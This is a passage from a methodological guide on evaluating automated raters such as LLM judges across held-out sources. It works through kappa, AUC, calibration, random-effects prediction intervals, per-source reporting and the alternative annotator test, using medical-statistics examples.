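Even a correctly run loop can become unsafe to repeat if the team uses its results to revise the judge. Suppose the team sees the 66%, reads the answers from developer D that the judge got wrong, and notices that D's models tend to restate the question at length. The team adds a line about this to the rubric and repeats the test. The code still keeps D's labels out of D's fold, but the team used those labels to write the new line. De Jong and colleagues describe the same cycle of revising and revalidating after their first model performed poorly, and warn that it can lead to arbitrary choices.

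Keeping the best of many versions causes a milder form of the problem. *Predictive Modeling for Diagnostic Tests with High Specificity, but Low Sensitivity* points out that when researchers use cross-validation to choose among a large number of approaches, the winner may do poorly on new data. For example, 20 versions of a prompt might all agree with the labels 75% of the time on new sources. If chance shifts each version's measured agreement independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 20 will score about 81%. Versions tested on the same items tend to get the same ones wrong, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.

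Dropping a held-out source has a similar effect. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that poor performance on some held-out studies may be a reason to exclude them. Excluding them can be a fair way to narrow a rater's intended use, for example by ruling out a language it handles badly. The failed result still belongs in the report, because the next source might resemble the one the team dropped.

The remedy is to keep all the data from one source out of fitting and tuning. *Predicting recovery following stroke* uses the term "lock box" for data that researchers set aside before any optimisation begins and open only after all tuning is complete. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* locked away data on 186 infants until the researchers had preregistered their features, preprocessing and algorithms. The AUC on those infants was 0.77, close to the cross-validated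 figure, so there was little sign of overfitting. But the researchers had drawn the infants at random from a single site, so the result is weak evidence about other sites. A lock box drawn at random from the sources a rater was fitted to would have the same limitation.

The team should choose the held-out source before it has any results, preferably one that resembles the sources the rater will be used on next. It helps if someone outside the team holds the labels. The team scores the source once, with the finished rater, and reports the result whatever it is. If the rater fails and the team revises it, the source becomes ordinary development data and the next version needs a new held-out source.

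The untouched source is still a sample of one. If the rater scored 78% to 88% across the folds and scores 80% on the untouched source, the team has no sign that redesign inflated its results. If it scores 60%, either the redesign overfitted the folds or the source is unusual, and the team can't tell which from that score alone.

Holding back a source also leaves less data for fitting, which is a serious loss for a team with only four or five sources. Collins and colleagues generally prefer to use all the available data for development and collect new data for a later test. A source that arrives after the team has frozen the rater serves the same purpose as a lock box without reducing the fitting data. A team that does use a lock box can add that source to the final fit after the test, as long as it states that the reported figure is for the earlier version.

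### Offsets for known sources

Some raters include a correction for each source. If one annotator usually grades half a point below the others, a rater that predicts individual annotators' scores can subtract half a point for that person. Similarly, if a judge overrates one developer's models, a team might lower the judge's scores for those models. These corrections improve results under an item-level split, where every test item comes from a known source, but a new source has no labels to estimate a correction from.

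A source-level test therefore can't use the held-out source's own offset, and usually uses the average offset instead. Debray and colleagues note that researchers validating a model on a new cluster can use that cluster's own baseline, a pooled one, or an average over the whole range of baselines, and that the choice typically changes calibration. Using the held-out source's own baseline measures how well the rater would do after local adjustment. That can be useful to know, but it differs from performance without local adjustment, so the protocol should specify which one the test measures.

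It might seem that estimating offsets is pointless if the rater will only meet new sources. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, studied this question for hospitals. In its simplest form, their mixed-effects model is

$$y_{ij}=\mathbf{x}_{ij}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the outcome for patient $j$ in hospital $i$, $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ holds the patient's characteristics, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ holds effects shared by all hospitals, $b_i$ is the hospital's offset, with variance $\tau^2$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. At a new hospital $b_i$ is unknown, so the model sets it to zero and predicts $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}$. The expected squared error is then

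$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{x}^{\top}(\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}-\boldsymbol{\beta}))^2\big]}_{\text{error in the shared effects}}+\tau^2+\sigma^2.$$

An ordinary regression that ignores hospitals has the same last two terms, so the mixed model can do better only by estimating the shared effects more precisely. It does this by accounting for the offset common to patients in the same hospital.

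In the simulations, this advantage was usually small. With $\tau=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the last two terms sum to 5. With 200 observations from 10 clusters, the total error was about 5.5 for the mixed model and 5.7 for ordinary regression. Spreading the 200 observations over 40 clusters instead of 5 had a larger effect, lowering the mixed model's error from 5.90 to 5.21. If raters behave similarly, a team with a fixed labelling budget should sample more sources rather than more items from each.

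Zhang and colleagues then predicted how long patients stayed in intensive care, using a database of 206 US hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by how far their average stay (on a log scale) was from the overall average. The 20 hospitals furthest from that average, with 626 stays, became the test set, and the next 10, with 813 stays, supplied the fitting data. Preprocessing, such as filling in missing values, used only figures from those 10 hospitals. Zhang and colleagues fitted both models ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the 813 stays.

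| Test data | Ordinary regression | Mixed model | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospitals, no offset | 0.5599 | 0.5319 | 5.0% |
| New stays at known hospitals, with offsets | 0.2233 | 0.2007 | 10.1% |

The mixed model did better at the new hospitals in all ten fits. The fits shared most of their data and were tested on the same 626 stays, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent tests would give. Zhang and colleagues also picked the hospitals for their unusual outcomes. They call the analysis a stress test and do not expect a 5% gain at a typical hospital. For the same reason, the much larger errors in the first row are not a fair measure of how much error increases when a model moves to a new hospital.

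An automated rater can likewise be fitted with an offset for each annotator or developer, so that one annotator's severity distorts the shared part of the rater less, and then score held-out sources without the offsets. The size of the benefit may well differ, since the study covered only linear models with continuous outcomes. It also assumed that offsets are unrelated to the characteristics in $\mathbf{x}$. That assumption fails if, for example, the most severe annotators label the longest answers, and a model that separates differences within annotators from differences between them may then work better. A team whose rater will serve both known and new annotators should report two figures, one for new items from known annotators, scored with offsets, and one for held-out annotators, scored without them.

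## Computing and reporting the results

After the held-out test, a team has the rater's verdicts or scores and the reference labels for each of $N$ sources. It must then choose what to measure within each source and how to combine the results across sources. The wrong measure can hide a failure within a source, and combining the results incorrectly can make data from six developers look like 1,200 independent observations.

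### Measures for verdicts

The simplest measure for a rater that gives verdicts is raw agreement, $p_o$, the fraction of items on which the verdict matches the label. It includes matches that happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were independent of the labels. For two classes, it is the share of outputs the rater marks bad times the share labeled bad, plus the share the rater marks good times the share labeled good. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

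Sensitivity and specificity look at the two kinds of error separately. If "bad" is the positive class,

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{bad responses flagged}}{\text{all bad responses}},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{\text{good responses passed}}{\text{all good responses}}.$$

Suppose an invented classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95.6% on three sources that differ only in how many of their responses are bad:

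| Share of bad responses | Raw agreement | Kappa | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.19 | 12% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.56 | 60% |
| 50% | 78% | 0.56 | 93% |

The classifier performs equally well on all three sources, but raw agreement is highest on the first and kappa is lowest there. A classifier that flagged nothing would reach 99% agreement on that source, with a kappa of 0. A difference in raw agreement or kappa between sources may therefore reflect only their different mixes of labels. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem, but they depend on the threshold and don't show how many flags are false alarms.

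Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random. It works with any number of raters and with ordered scales, on which a difference of four points can count for more than a difference of one. With two raters and unordered labels it nearly equals kappa. It also depends on the mix of labels, and it doesn't reveal who is responsible for the disagreement. A group of five consistent annotators and one poor automated rater can still have a fairly high alpha. (Whether the rater agrees with the annotators well enough to replace one of them is a separate question, which the alternative annotator test addresses.)

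### Measures for scores and probabilities

For a rater that gives scores, rank correlation measures how well it puts responses in order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's rank by score and its rank by label, Spearman's version for $n$ items without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

When the labels have only two classes, the usual measure of ordering is AUC. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative items, and $s$ for the rater's score,

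$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\;\sum_{j\in -}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big).$$

Medical papers often call this the C-statistic. Adding two points to every score the rater gives changes neither measure, but it could push every response over a pass mark.

Calibration measures detect shifts of this kind when the rater gives a probability $\hat p$. The definitions that Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, give for medical models carry over directly. On the held-out source, the team fits

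$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1)=a+b\,\text{logit}(\hat p),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The calibration slope is $b$, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, with $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, responses given a 90% probability of being bad are bad 75% of the time. The calibration intercept, or calibration-in-the-large, is the value of $a$ with $b$ fixed at 1, ideally 0. An intercept of 0.5 means responses given a 20% probability are bad about 29% of the time. Good calibration is not enough on its own, since a rater that gives every response the source's overall frequency of bad responses has a perfect intercept but doesn't distinguish between any two responses.

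### What 21 judges scored on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues argue that kappa should be the main figure reported for prompted judges. In their study, raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. A judge with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of about 0.49.

They attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement among three possible labels (first answer better, second better, tie), but that can't be the whole explanation. The definition of kappa implies

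$$p_o-\kappa=(1-p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

With 85% agreement and a chance level of one third, kappa would be about 0.78, which is 7.5 points below raw agreement. The rest of the gap is probably there because their raw agreement leaves out items that people labelled as ties, while kappa seems to include them. A judge that rarely recognises ties would then have a lower kappa but the same raw agreement. A team that reports both measures should compute them on the same items.

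The formula also explains why the gap is smaller on the other two benchmarks. With two equally common labels, the gap equals the judge's error rate, and the judges made the fewest errors on RewardBench. The gap also depends on the judge. On JudgeBench it ranged from 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 96% of the time, to 38.5 points for Mixtral 8x22B, which was right 66% of the time.

The ranking of the judges also changed between benchmarks, with 11 of the 21 moving by four or more places. DeepSeek V3.2 was third on MT-Bench and thirteenth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. Spearman's correlation between the published rankings is 0.50 for MT-Bench and JudgeBench, 0.51 for MT-Bench and RewardBench, and 0.89 for JudgeBench and RewardBench. MT-Bench's ranking therefore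 differs most from the others, which is consistent with its labels recording preferences.

Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, since adjacent judges in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than a point of kappa on average. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A judge with 80% agreement on the 350 items of JudgeBench has a standard error of about 4 points on kappa, which is enough to swap adjacent judges but far too little to explain a fall of ten places.

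### One AUC for each source

A team can compute AUC separately within each held-out source, or pool the scores from all folds and compute it once. Pooling compares positive items from one source with negative items from another, but in a leave-one-source-out loop, a different rater scores each source. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can bias the estimate arbitrarily.

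The bias arises because removing items changes the mix of labels in the fitting data. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* illustrates this with 20 items, 5 of them positive. Leaving out a positive item leaves 4 positives among the other 19 (21%), while leaving out a negative item leaves 5 (26%). A model whose scores are pulled towards the proportion of positives in its fitting data will therefore score held-out positives lower than held-out negatives.

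The effect can be large. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, fitted logistic regression to random data, where a fair test would give an AUC of 0.5. Leaving out one item at a time and pooling the predictions gave an average AUC of 0.23. A dummy model that simply predicted the negative of the average label in its fitting data scored 1.0. Its AUC fell as the folds grew, reaching 0.55 when 100 of 250 to 300 items were left out.

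Those folds were random, however, and whole sources can differ much more in their labels. Take three invented sources of 200 responses each, and a useless rater that gives every response the share of bad responses in its fitting data:

| Held-out source | Bad responses | Score given to all its responses | AUC within the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Y | 30% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Z | 50% | 0.20 | 0.5 |

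The pooled AUC is 0.29, which makes the rater look systematically wrong. Pooling can also make a model look better than it is, as it did with the X-ray network of Zech and colleagues.

*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* reports that pooling and averaging performed similarly in preliminary experiments. That may well hold for ordinary cross-validation, where the folds resemble one another, but it is weak evidence for the case where each fold is a different source. Austin and colleagues' remedy is to drop a few items from the fitting data so that every fold has the same mix of labels. With whole sources, it is simpler to compute AUC within each source and average the results. The average does not show whether scores from different sources are on the same scale, so a team that will use one threshold everywhere also needs sensitivity and specificity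 for each source.

A source with only one class has no AUC, because $n_+n_-$ is zero and there are no positive-negative pairs to compare. Kappa is also uninformative. For example, RewardBench's standard loader for judges that write out their verdicts puts the better response first in every pair, so all the labels are the same, $p_e$ equals $p_o$, and kappa is 0 for any judge that makes at least one mistake. Norman and colleagues randomised the order and obtained kappas between 0.616 and 0.898. A source that contains only harmful prompts has no similar fix, so only sensitivity can be reported.

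### Six developers, worked in full

In a new hypothetical example, a team holds out each of six developers in turn and tests a rater on 200 responses from that developer. The rater's accuracy on developer $i$ is $m_i$, with sampling variance $S_i^2=m_i(1-m_i)/200$.

| Developer | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.00053 |
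| 2 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.89 | 0.00064 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.00045 |
| 4 | 142 | 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.00103 |
| 5 | 172 | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.00060 |
| 6 | 166 | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.00071 |

The mean accuracy is $\bar m=5.03/6=0.838$. If the team treats the 1,200 responses as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.838\times0.162}{1200}}=0.0106,$$

and the 95% interval is $0.838\pm1.96\times0.0106$, or 0.82 to 0.86. This is a reasonable interval for new responses from the same six developers. It says nothing about other developers.

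To learn about developers in general, the team has to treat the six accuracies as the sample. Their variance is

$$s^2=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(m_i-\bar m)^2=\frac{0.02268}{5}=0.00454,$$

so the standard deviation is 0.067 and the standard error of the mean is $0.067/\sqrt6=0.0275$. With six values, the multiplier comes from a $t$-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and is 2.571 instead of 1.96. The interval for the mean is $0.838\pm2.571\times0.0275$, or 0.77 to 0.91, more than three times as wide as the first one. Labelling more responses from the same developers would barely narrow it. With 20,000 responses per developer and the same accuracies, it would still run from 0.77 to 0.91, while the interval that treats responses as independent would shrink to about 0.836 to 0.840.

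Some of the spread between the six accuracies is sampling noise. The average of the six sampling variances is 0.00066, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the real variance between developers:

$$\hat\tau^2=0.00454-0.00066=0.00388,\qquad \hat\tau=0.062.$$

Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.026, so most of the variation is real.

The interval from 0.77 to 0.91 concerns the average over developers. A company about to use the rater on one new developer needs a prediction interval, which combines the uncertainty about the average with the variation around it:

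$$\bar m\pm t\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}=0.838\pm2.571\sqrt{0.00388+0.00076}=0.838\pm0.175.$$

The interval for the rater's true accuracy on the new developer runs from 0.66 to 1.01. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the effective upper limit is 1. An accuracy measured on another 200 responses would vary slightly more.

The 5 degrees of freedom ($N-1$) follow the current handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Snell and colleagues use $N-2$, which would lower the limit to 0.65. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* presents $N-2$ as a compromise, because the right number also depends on the amount of heterogeneity and the precision of each study.

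Kokkinakis, Kritsotakis and colleagues (2023) reported a similar contrast in *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, which used data on 633 emergency abdominal operations at 11 centres in Greece and Cyprus. Resampling patients gave an AUC of 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.81. They then held out each of the seven centres with at least 50 patients in turn, and the prediction interval for a new centre was 0.64 to 0.93. A reader who saw only the first interval would not know that the model might do little better than guessing at a new hospital.

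### The logit scale

The impossible upper limit of 1.01 suggests that accuracy is the wrong scale for a symmetrical interval. A rater with an average accuracy of 0.84 can be 0.25 worse than average on some developer's outputs but at most 0.16 better. The logit, defined above for probabilities, stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and has no upper limit.

On that scale, the six accuracies become 1.99, 1.73, 2.20, 0.90, 1.82 and 1.59. Their mean is 1.703 and their variance is 0.2015. The sampling variance of each logit is approximately $1/[200\,m_i(1-m_i)]$, which averages 0.0406, so $\hat\tau^2=0.161$. The squared standard error of the mean is $0.2015/6=0.0336$. The prediction interval is

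$$1.703\pm2.571\sqrt{0.161+0.0336}=1.703\pm1.134,$$

or 0.570 to 2.837. Converted back with $1/(1+e^{-x})$, this is 0.64 to 0.94. The interval for the mean becomes 0.77 to 0.90.

| Question | Accuracy scale | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on new responses from these six developers | 0.82 to 0.86 | – |
| Average accuracy over developers like these | 0.77 to 0.91 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Accuracy on one new developer | 0.66 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.94 |

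Snell and colleagues tested the same logit transformation on AUC. They simulated a medical model's performance in 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, large enough to make sampling noise negligible. The distribution of AUC across studies was often skewed, especially when the effects of the predictors varied a lot, and the logit made it much closer to normal. The calibration intercept and slope were usually close to normal without any transformation. The simulation did not cover accuracy, but accuracy, like AUC, cannot exceed 1. If a rater makes no errors on a source, the logit of its accuracy is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of correct verdicts and the number of incorrect ones.

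### Sources of unequal size

The six developers all supplied 200 responses, so a simple average was adequate. When sources differ in size, the standard approach is random-effects pooling, which assumes

$$m_i\sim \mathcal N(\mu_i,S_i^2),\qquad \mu_i\sim \mathcal N(\mu,\tau^2).$$

Each source has its own true performance $\mu_i$, scattered around an average $\mu$, and the measured $m_i$ adds sampling noise. The estimate of $\mu$ is a weighted average with weights

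$$w_i=\frac{1}{S_i^2+\hat\tau^2}.$$

When $\hat\tau^2$ is large compared with the sampling variances, all sources get about equal weight, because a thousand more items from one developer add little information about the others. In the example, the weights lie between 15% and 17%, and the pooled accuracy is 0.841.

Leaving $\hat\tau^2$ out of the weights gives a common-effect analysis, which assumes that the rater is equally accurate on every source. Here the pooled accuracy would be 0.852, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.87. The average rises because accuracies near 1 have small sampling variances and so get more weight. Developer 3, on which the rater did best, would get 23% of the weight, and developer 4, on which it did worst, would get 10%. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* found the same mistake in medicine. Of 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model,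 26 had potentially moderate or large heterogeneity.

Software normally estimates $\tau^2$ by restricted maximum likelihood instead of by the subtraction used above. For the six developers, this gives a slightly lower $\hat\tau$, about 0.059.

Many papers summarise heterogeneity with $I^2$, the share of the variation between results that is not sampling noise:

$$I^2=\frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+S^2}\times100\%,$$

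where $S^2$ is a typical sampling variance. For the six developers it is $0.00388/0.00454$, or 85%. As a share, it depends on how many items each source has. With the same real variation between developers, $I^2$ would be about 60% with 50 responses from each and 98% with 2,000. A high $I^2$ can therefore accompany differences too small to matter, and a low one can mean that the sources were too small to reveal anything. The standard deviation $\hat\tau$ and the prediction interval are more useful because they are in the units of the measure itself.

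### Resampling whole sources

When a measure has no convenient formula for its standard error, the team can estimate the error with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the team's data with replacement. The choice of which units to resample determines which uncertainty the bootstrap measures.

Resampling responses within each developer captures only sampling noise, and in the example it again gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.86. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Cross-Study Validation of Prediction Methods*, Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015) resample patients within studies only to capture this noise, and use a separate model for real differences between studies.

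To include differences between developers, the team draws six developers with replacement, takes all the responses from each one drawn, computes the average, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages runs from about 0.78 to 0.88. This interval is better than 0.82 to 0.86 but narrower than the 0.77 to 0.91 from the $t$-distribution, because the bootstrap doesn't account for having only six developers. A third of the samples leave out developer 4. The interval is still for the average, not for the next developer.

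If the same annotators labelled every developer's responses, resampling developers leaves the annotators fixed. The resulting interval therefore applies to new developers judged by those same annotators.

### When there are only a few sources

All these methods have to estimate the variation between sources, and a handful of sources provides little information about it. In the example, a rough 95% interval for the standard deviation between developers runs from 0.03 to 0.16. That range includes differences small enough to be a minor problem and differences so large that the rater's accuracy on a new developer would be almost unpredictable.

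The estimate can also depend on a single source, because no formula can account for a kind of developer that is missing from the sample. If the team had not tested developer 4, the other five would have given a mean of 0.864, a $\hat\tau$ of 0.012 and a prediction interval of 0.82 to 0.91. An accuracy of 0.71 would have been far outside that interval.

*Random effects meta‐analysis* reports simulations in which conventional confidence intervals for the average are too short when there are few studies and substantial heterogeneity, and need at least ten studies for reasonable coverage. Intervals based on the $t$-distribution do better, but can be uselessly wide with two or three studies. Cochrane's handbook recommends prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, and warns that with fewer they can look spuriously wide or narrow.

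Newer methods are more reliable on average. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report intervals that typically cover 95% of new effects when there are more than three studies. The method in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) also improves coverage over conventional intervals, but its intervals are modestly wider.

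But a method whose prediction intervals have good coverage on average can still produce an interval that covers far too little. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies and measured how much of the true distribution each interval covered. With few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of it and some covered much less, but coverage can still average 95% in such cases. A team has only one interval and can't know which kind it has, so it can't assume that "0.64 to 0.94" will contain the rater's accuracy on 95% of future developers.

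When there are three or four sources, the individual results are more informative than any summary. Bounding the share of sources on which the rater would fail is an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

### Stable ranking, unstable calibration

One measure can stay stable across sources while another varies, so a team needs to check heterogeneity separately for each measure it relies on. For example, *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* (van de Meent, Bel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for pregnancies in which the fetus grows too slowly, which predicts the baby's risk of death or serious complications. The researchers developed it using 1,453 pregnancies from six Dutch hospitals. As a check on the main analysis, they repeated the development with each hospital held out in turn and pooled the results with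 a random-effects model.

| Measure | Pooled result | 95% interval | $I^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0% |
| Calibration slope | 0.95 | 0.86 to 1.05 | 0% |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0.04 | −0.42 to 0.50 | 83.4% |

The model ranked pregnancies by risk about equally well at all six hospitals. Its average predicted risk was about right overall, but not at every hospital. The interval from −0.42 to 0.50 on the log-odds scale is wide. For pregnancies with a predicted risk of 38.5%, the overall rate in the data, it corresponds to a true average risk between 29% and 51%.

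Most of the variation came from one hospital, Groningen, with 147 pregnancies. Van de Meent and colleagues suggest that its small sample may be the reason, and they found no heterogeneity among the three largest hospitals. Neither point is entirely convincing, since $I^2$ already allows for the larger sampling noise of small hospitals, and three hospitals are too few to rule out heterogeneity. But Van de Meent and colleagues call the analysis only an impression of how consistent the model is, because they calculated that a full validation would need 1,816 pregnancies per hospital and the largest had 416. The same caution applies to the two values of 0%.

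An automated rater with this pattern would be suitable for picking the best of several answers to the same prompt, because only the ranking matters there. But if a company used it to block every response with a predicted risk above 30%, it could block far too many responses for one customer and far too few for another, even if its AUC were excellent for both.

### What to report

Readers can check a held-out test only if the report gives the results for each source, and medical papers suggest that authors often leave them out. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 heart-disease models built on data from several centres. Thirty-nine of the analyses did not account for patients coming from different centres, 23 papers did not describe the kind of centre, and only 9 gave the number of patients in each. The table below lists the minimum to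 report for automated raters, with figures from the six-developer example where they apply. For prompted judges, Norman and colleagues would add the effect of swapping the order of the answers and the agreement between at least three repeated runs.

| Report | Details |
|---|---|
| Held-out sources | What kind they are, how many, the name of each, and any known links to the fitting data |
| Size and labels | Number of items in each source, and how many have each label |
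| Fitted parts | Which ones the team refitted in every fold, and which it did not |
| Result for every source | The chosen measure with an interval, including the worst source (developer 4: 0.71, 0.64 to 0.77) |
| Simple baseline | Agreement reached by always giving the commonest verdict |
| Errors by class | Sensitivity and specificity for each source, at the threshold the rater will use |
| Calibration | Intercept and slope for each source, if the rater gives probabilities |
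| Average over sources | An interval that treats sources as the sample (0.84, 0.77 to 0.91) |
| Variation between sources | Standard deviation after removing sampling noise (0.062), not $I^2$ alone |
| Prediction interval | Limits, scale and degrees of freedom (0.64 to 0.94, logit, 5), or a statement that there were too few sources |
| Exclusions and mergers | Every source the team dropped or combined, the reason, and the results with it included |

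## Holding out human annotators

Holding out an annotator can mean two things. In a prediction test, a team removes one person's labels from the fitting data and measures how well the rater predicts them. In a replacement test, the team removes the person from the reference panel, whose labels serve as the standard, and measures whether the rater agrees with the rest of the panel as well as that person did. A replacement test doesn't require removing anyone's labels from the fitting data, so on its own it is not a source-level test.

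A rater's agreement with individual annotators can differ greatly from its result in a replacement test, which removes one annotator and compares how well the rater and that annotator match the others. Suppose five annotators label 100 answers as good or bad, and on every answer exactly one disagrees with the other four. Each annotator is the odd one out on 20 answers. A rater that always gives the majority verdict matches each annotator's labels 80% of the time, but it outperforms every annotator in the replacement test. On the 20 answers where the removed annotator disagreed, the rater matches all four remaining people and the annotator matches none. On the other 80, the rater and the annotator give the same verdict. A sixth annotator from a stricter labelling firm might agree with the rater far less than 80% of the time, and the replacement test would not reveal this because all its labels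 come from the first five.

### Predicting a new annotator

A prediction test is the leave-one-source-out loop with people as the sources. For each annotator $a$, it gives $m_a$, the raw agreement between that person's labels and a rater fitted without that annotator. Deleting the person's rows may not be enough, because many datasets store only a majority vote, and the team has to recompute every vote without annotator $a$. (If three people voted good, good and bad, removing one of the "good" votes leaves a tie.) If other annotators' labels for the same items stay in the fitting data, the test measures how well the rater agrees with a new person on items it was fitted to. To make the items new as well, the team has to drop them from the fitting data, just as it had to remove both a row and a column when developers and labelling firms were crossed.

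The team also needs to know how predictable the person is. A natural yardstick is $c_a$, the average share of other annotators who gave an item the same label as annotator $a$. These invented figures are for a rater fitted with an offset for each annotator:

| Annotator | Agreement with labels in fitting | Agreement when held out ($m_a$) | Agreement with other annotators ($c_a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
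| 1 | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 3 | 84% | 68% | 67% |
| 4 | 85% | 67% | 81% |

Annotator 3 has unusual standards. Without an offset for this person, the rater predicts their labels about as well as a colleague would, so the rater isn't at fault, but the 84% was a poor estimate of how well it would predict the labels of someone equally unusual. The result for annotator 4 is more worrying, because this person's labels match their colleagues' but not the rater's. Perhaps annotator 4 labelled most of the medical answers, so holding out their labels left few medical examples for fitting the rater. Comparing the rater's errors on medical and other answers would help to show whether this is the cause.

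Lowmanstone and colleagues found that such predictions work best for people who tend to agree with others, which is another reason to report $c_a$. Without it, $m_a$ partly measures how typical the annotator is. Once the team has $m_a$ for every annotator, it can compute the average and the prediction interval as in the example with six developers, using the annotators as the sample.

This test requires a dataset that records who gave each label. Benchmarks with artificial preferences are at best a partial substitute. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four answers to each prompt in different styles, then write new prompts that each suited one of the four, such as one asking for an explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the matching answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This measures whether a reward model follows a preference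 that the prompt makes clear. Annotators' preferences are usually not in the prompt, and the benchmark's styles are combinations of settings such as formality and conciseness, so even a high score would not show that a reward model can predict new people's preferences.

### The alternative annotator test

The best-known replacement test is the alternative annotator test, introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It is meant for a team that has at least three annotators and perhaps 50 to 100 items, and wants to decide whether a judge can do the rest of the labelling.

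The test removes each annotator in turn. Let $H_i$ be the set of annotators who labelled item $i$, and $h_k(x_i)$ the label that annotator $k$ gave it. With annotator $j$ removed, the judge's alignment score on the item is the share of the remaining annotators whose label it matches:

$$S(f,x_i,j)=\frac{1}{|H_i|-1}\sum_{k\in H_i,\,k\neq j}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=h_k(x_i)].$$

The removed annotator gets a score $S(h_j,x_i,j)$ in the same way, with $h_j(x_i)$ in place of $f(x_i)$. For numerical ratings, the score is instead the negative of the root-mean-square difference from the remaining annotators' ratings. For free text, it is the average similarity to the remaining annotators' text.

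For each item $i$, let $W^f_i=1$ if the judge's score is at least as high as the annotator's, and $W^h_i=1$ if the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie sets both to 1. Averaging each over the items that annotator $j$ labelled gives the advantage probabilities $\rho^f_j$ and $\rho^h_j$.

The judge doesn't have to be better than the annotator. Calderon and colleagues subtract a margin $\varepsilon$ from the annotator's side, because a judge is cheaper than a person. The null hypothesis is

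$$H_0:\ \rho^f_j\le\rho^h_j-\varepsilon.$$

The team tests it with a paired t-test on the differences $d_i=W^h_i-W^f_i$. If $\bar d$ is their mean, $s$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of items,

$$t=\frac{\bar d-\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

A sufficiently negative $t$ rejects the null hypothesis, and the judge is then said to win against that annotator.

With $m$ annotators there are $m$ p-values, which depend on one another because the panels overlap. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to $q$, usually 0.05. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $r$ for which

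$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{r}{m}\cdot\frac{q}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m}.$$

The judge wins against the annotators with the $r$ smallest p-values. Its winning rate is $\omega=r/m$, and it passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging $\rho^f_j$ over annotators instead of using the winning rate, which can take only four values when there are three annotators.

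### One annotator, worked through

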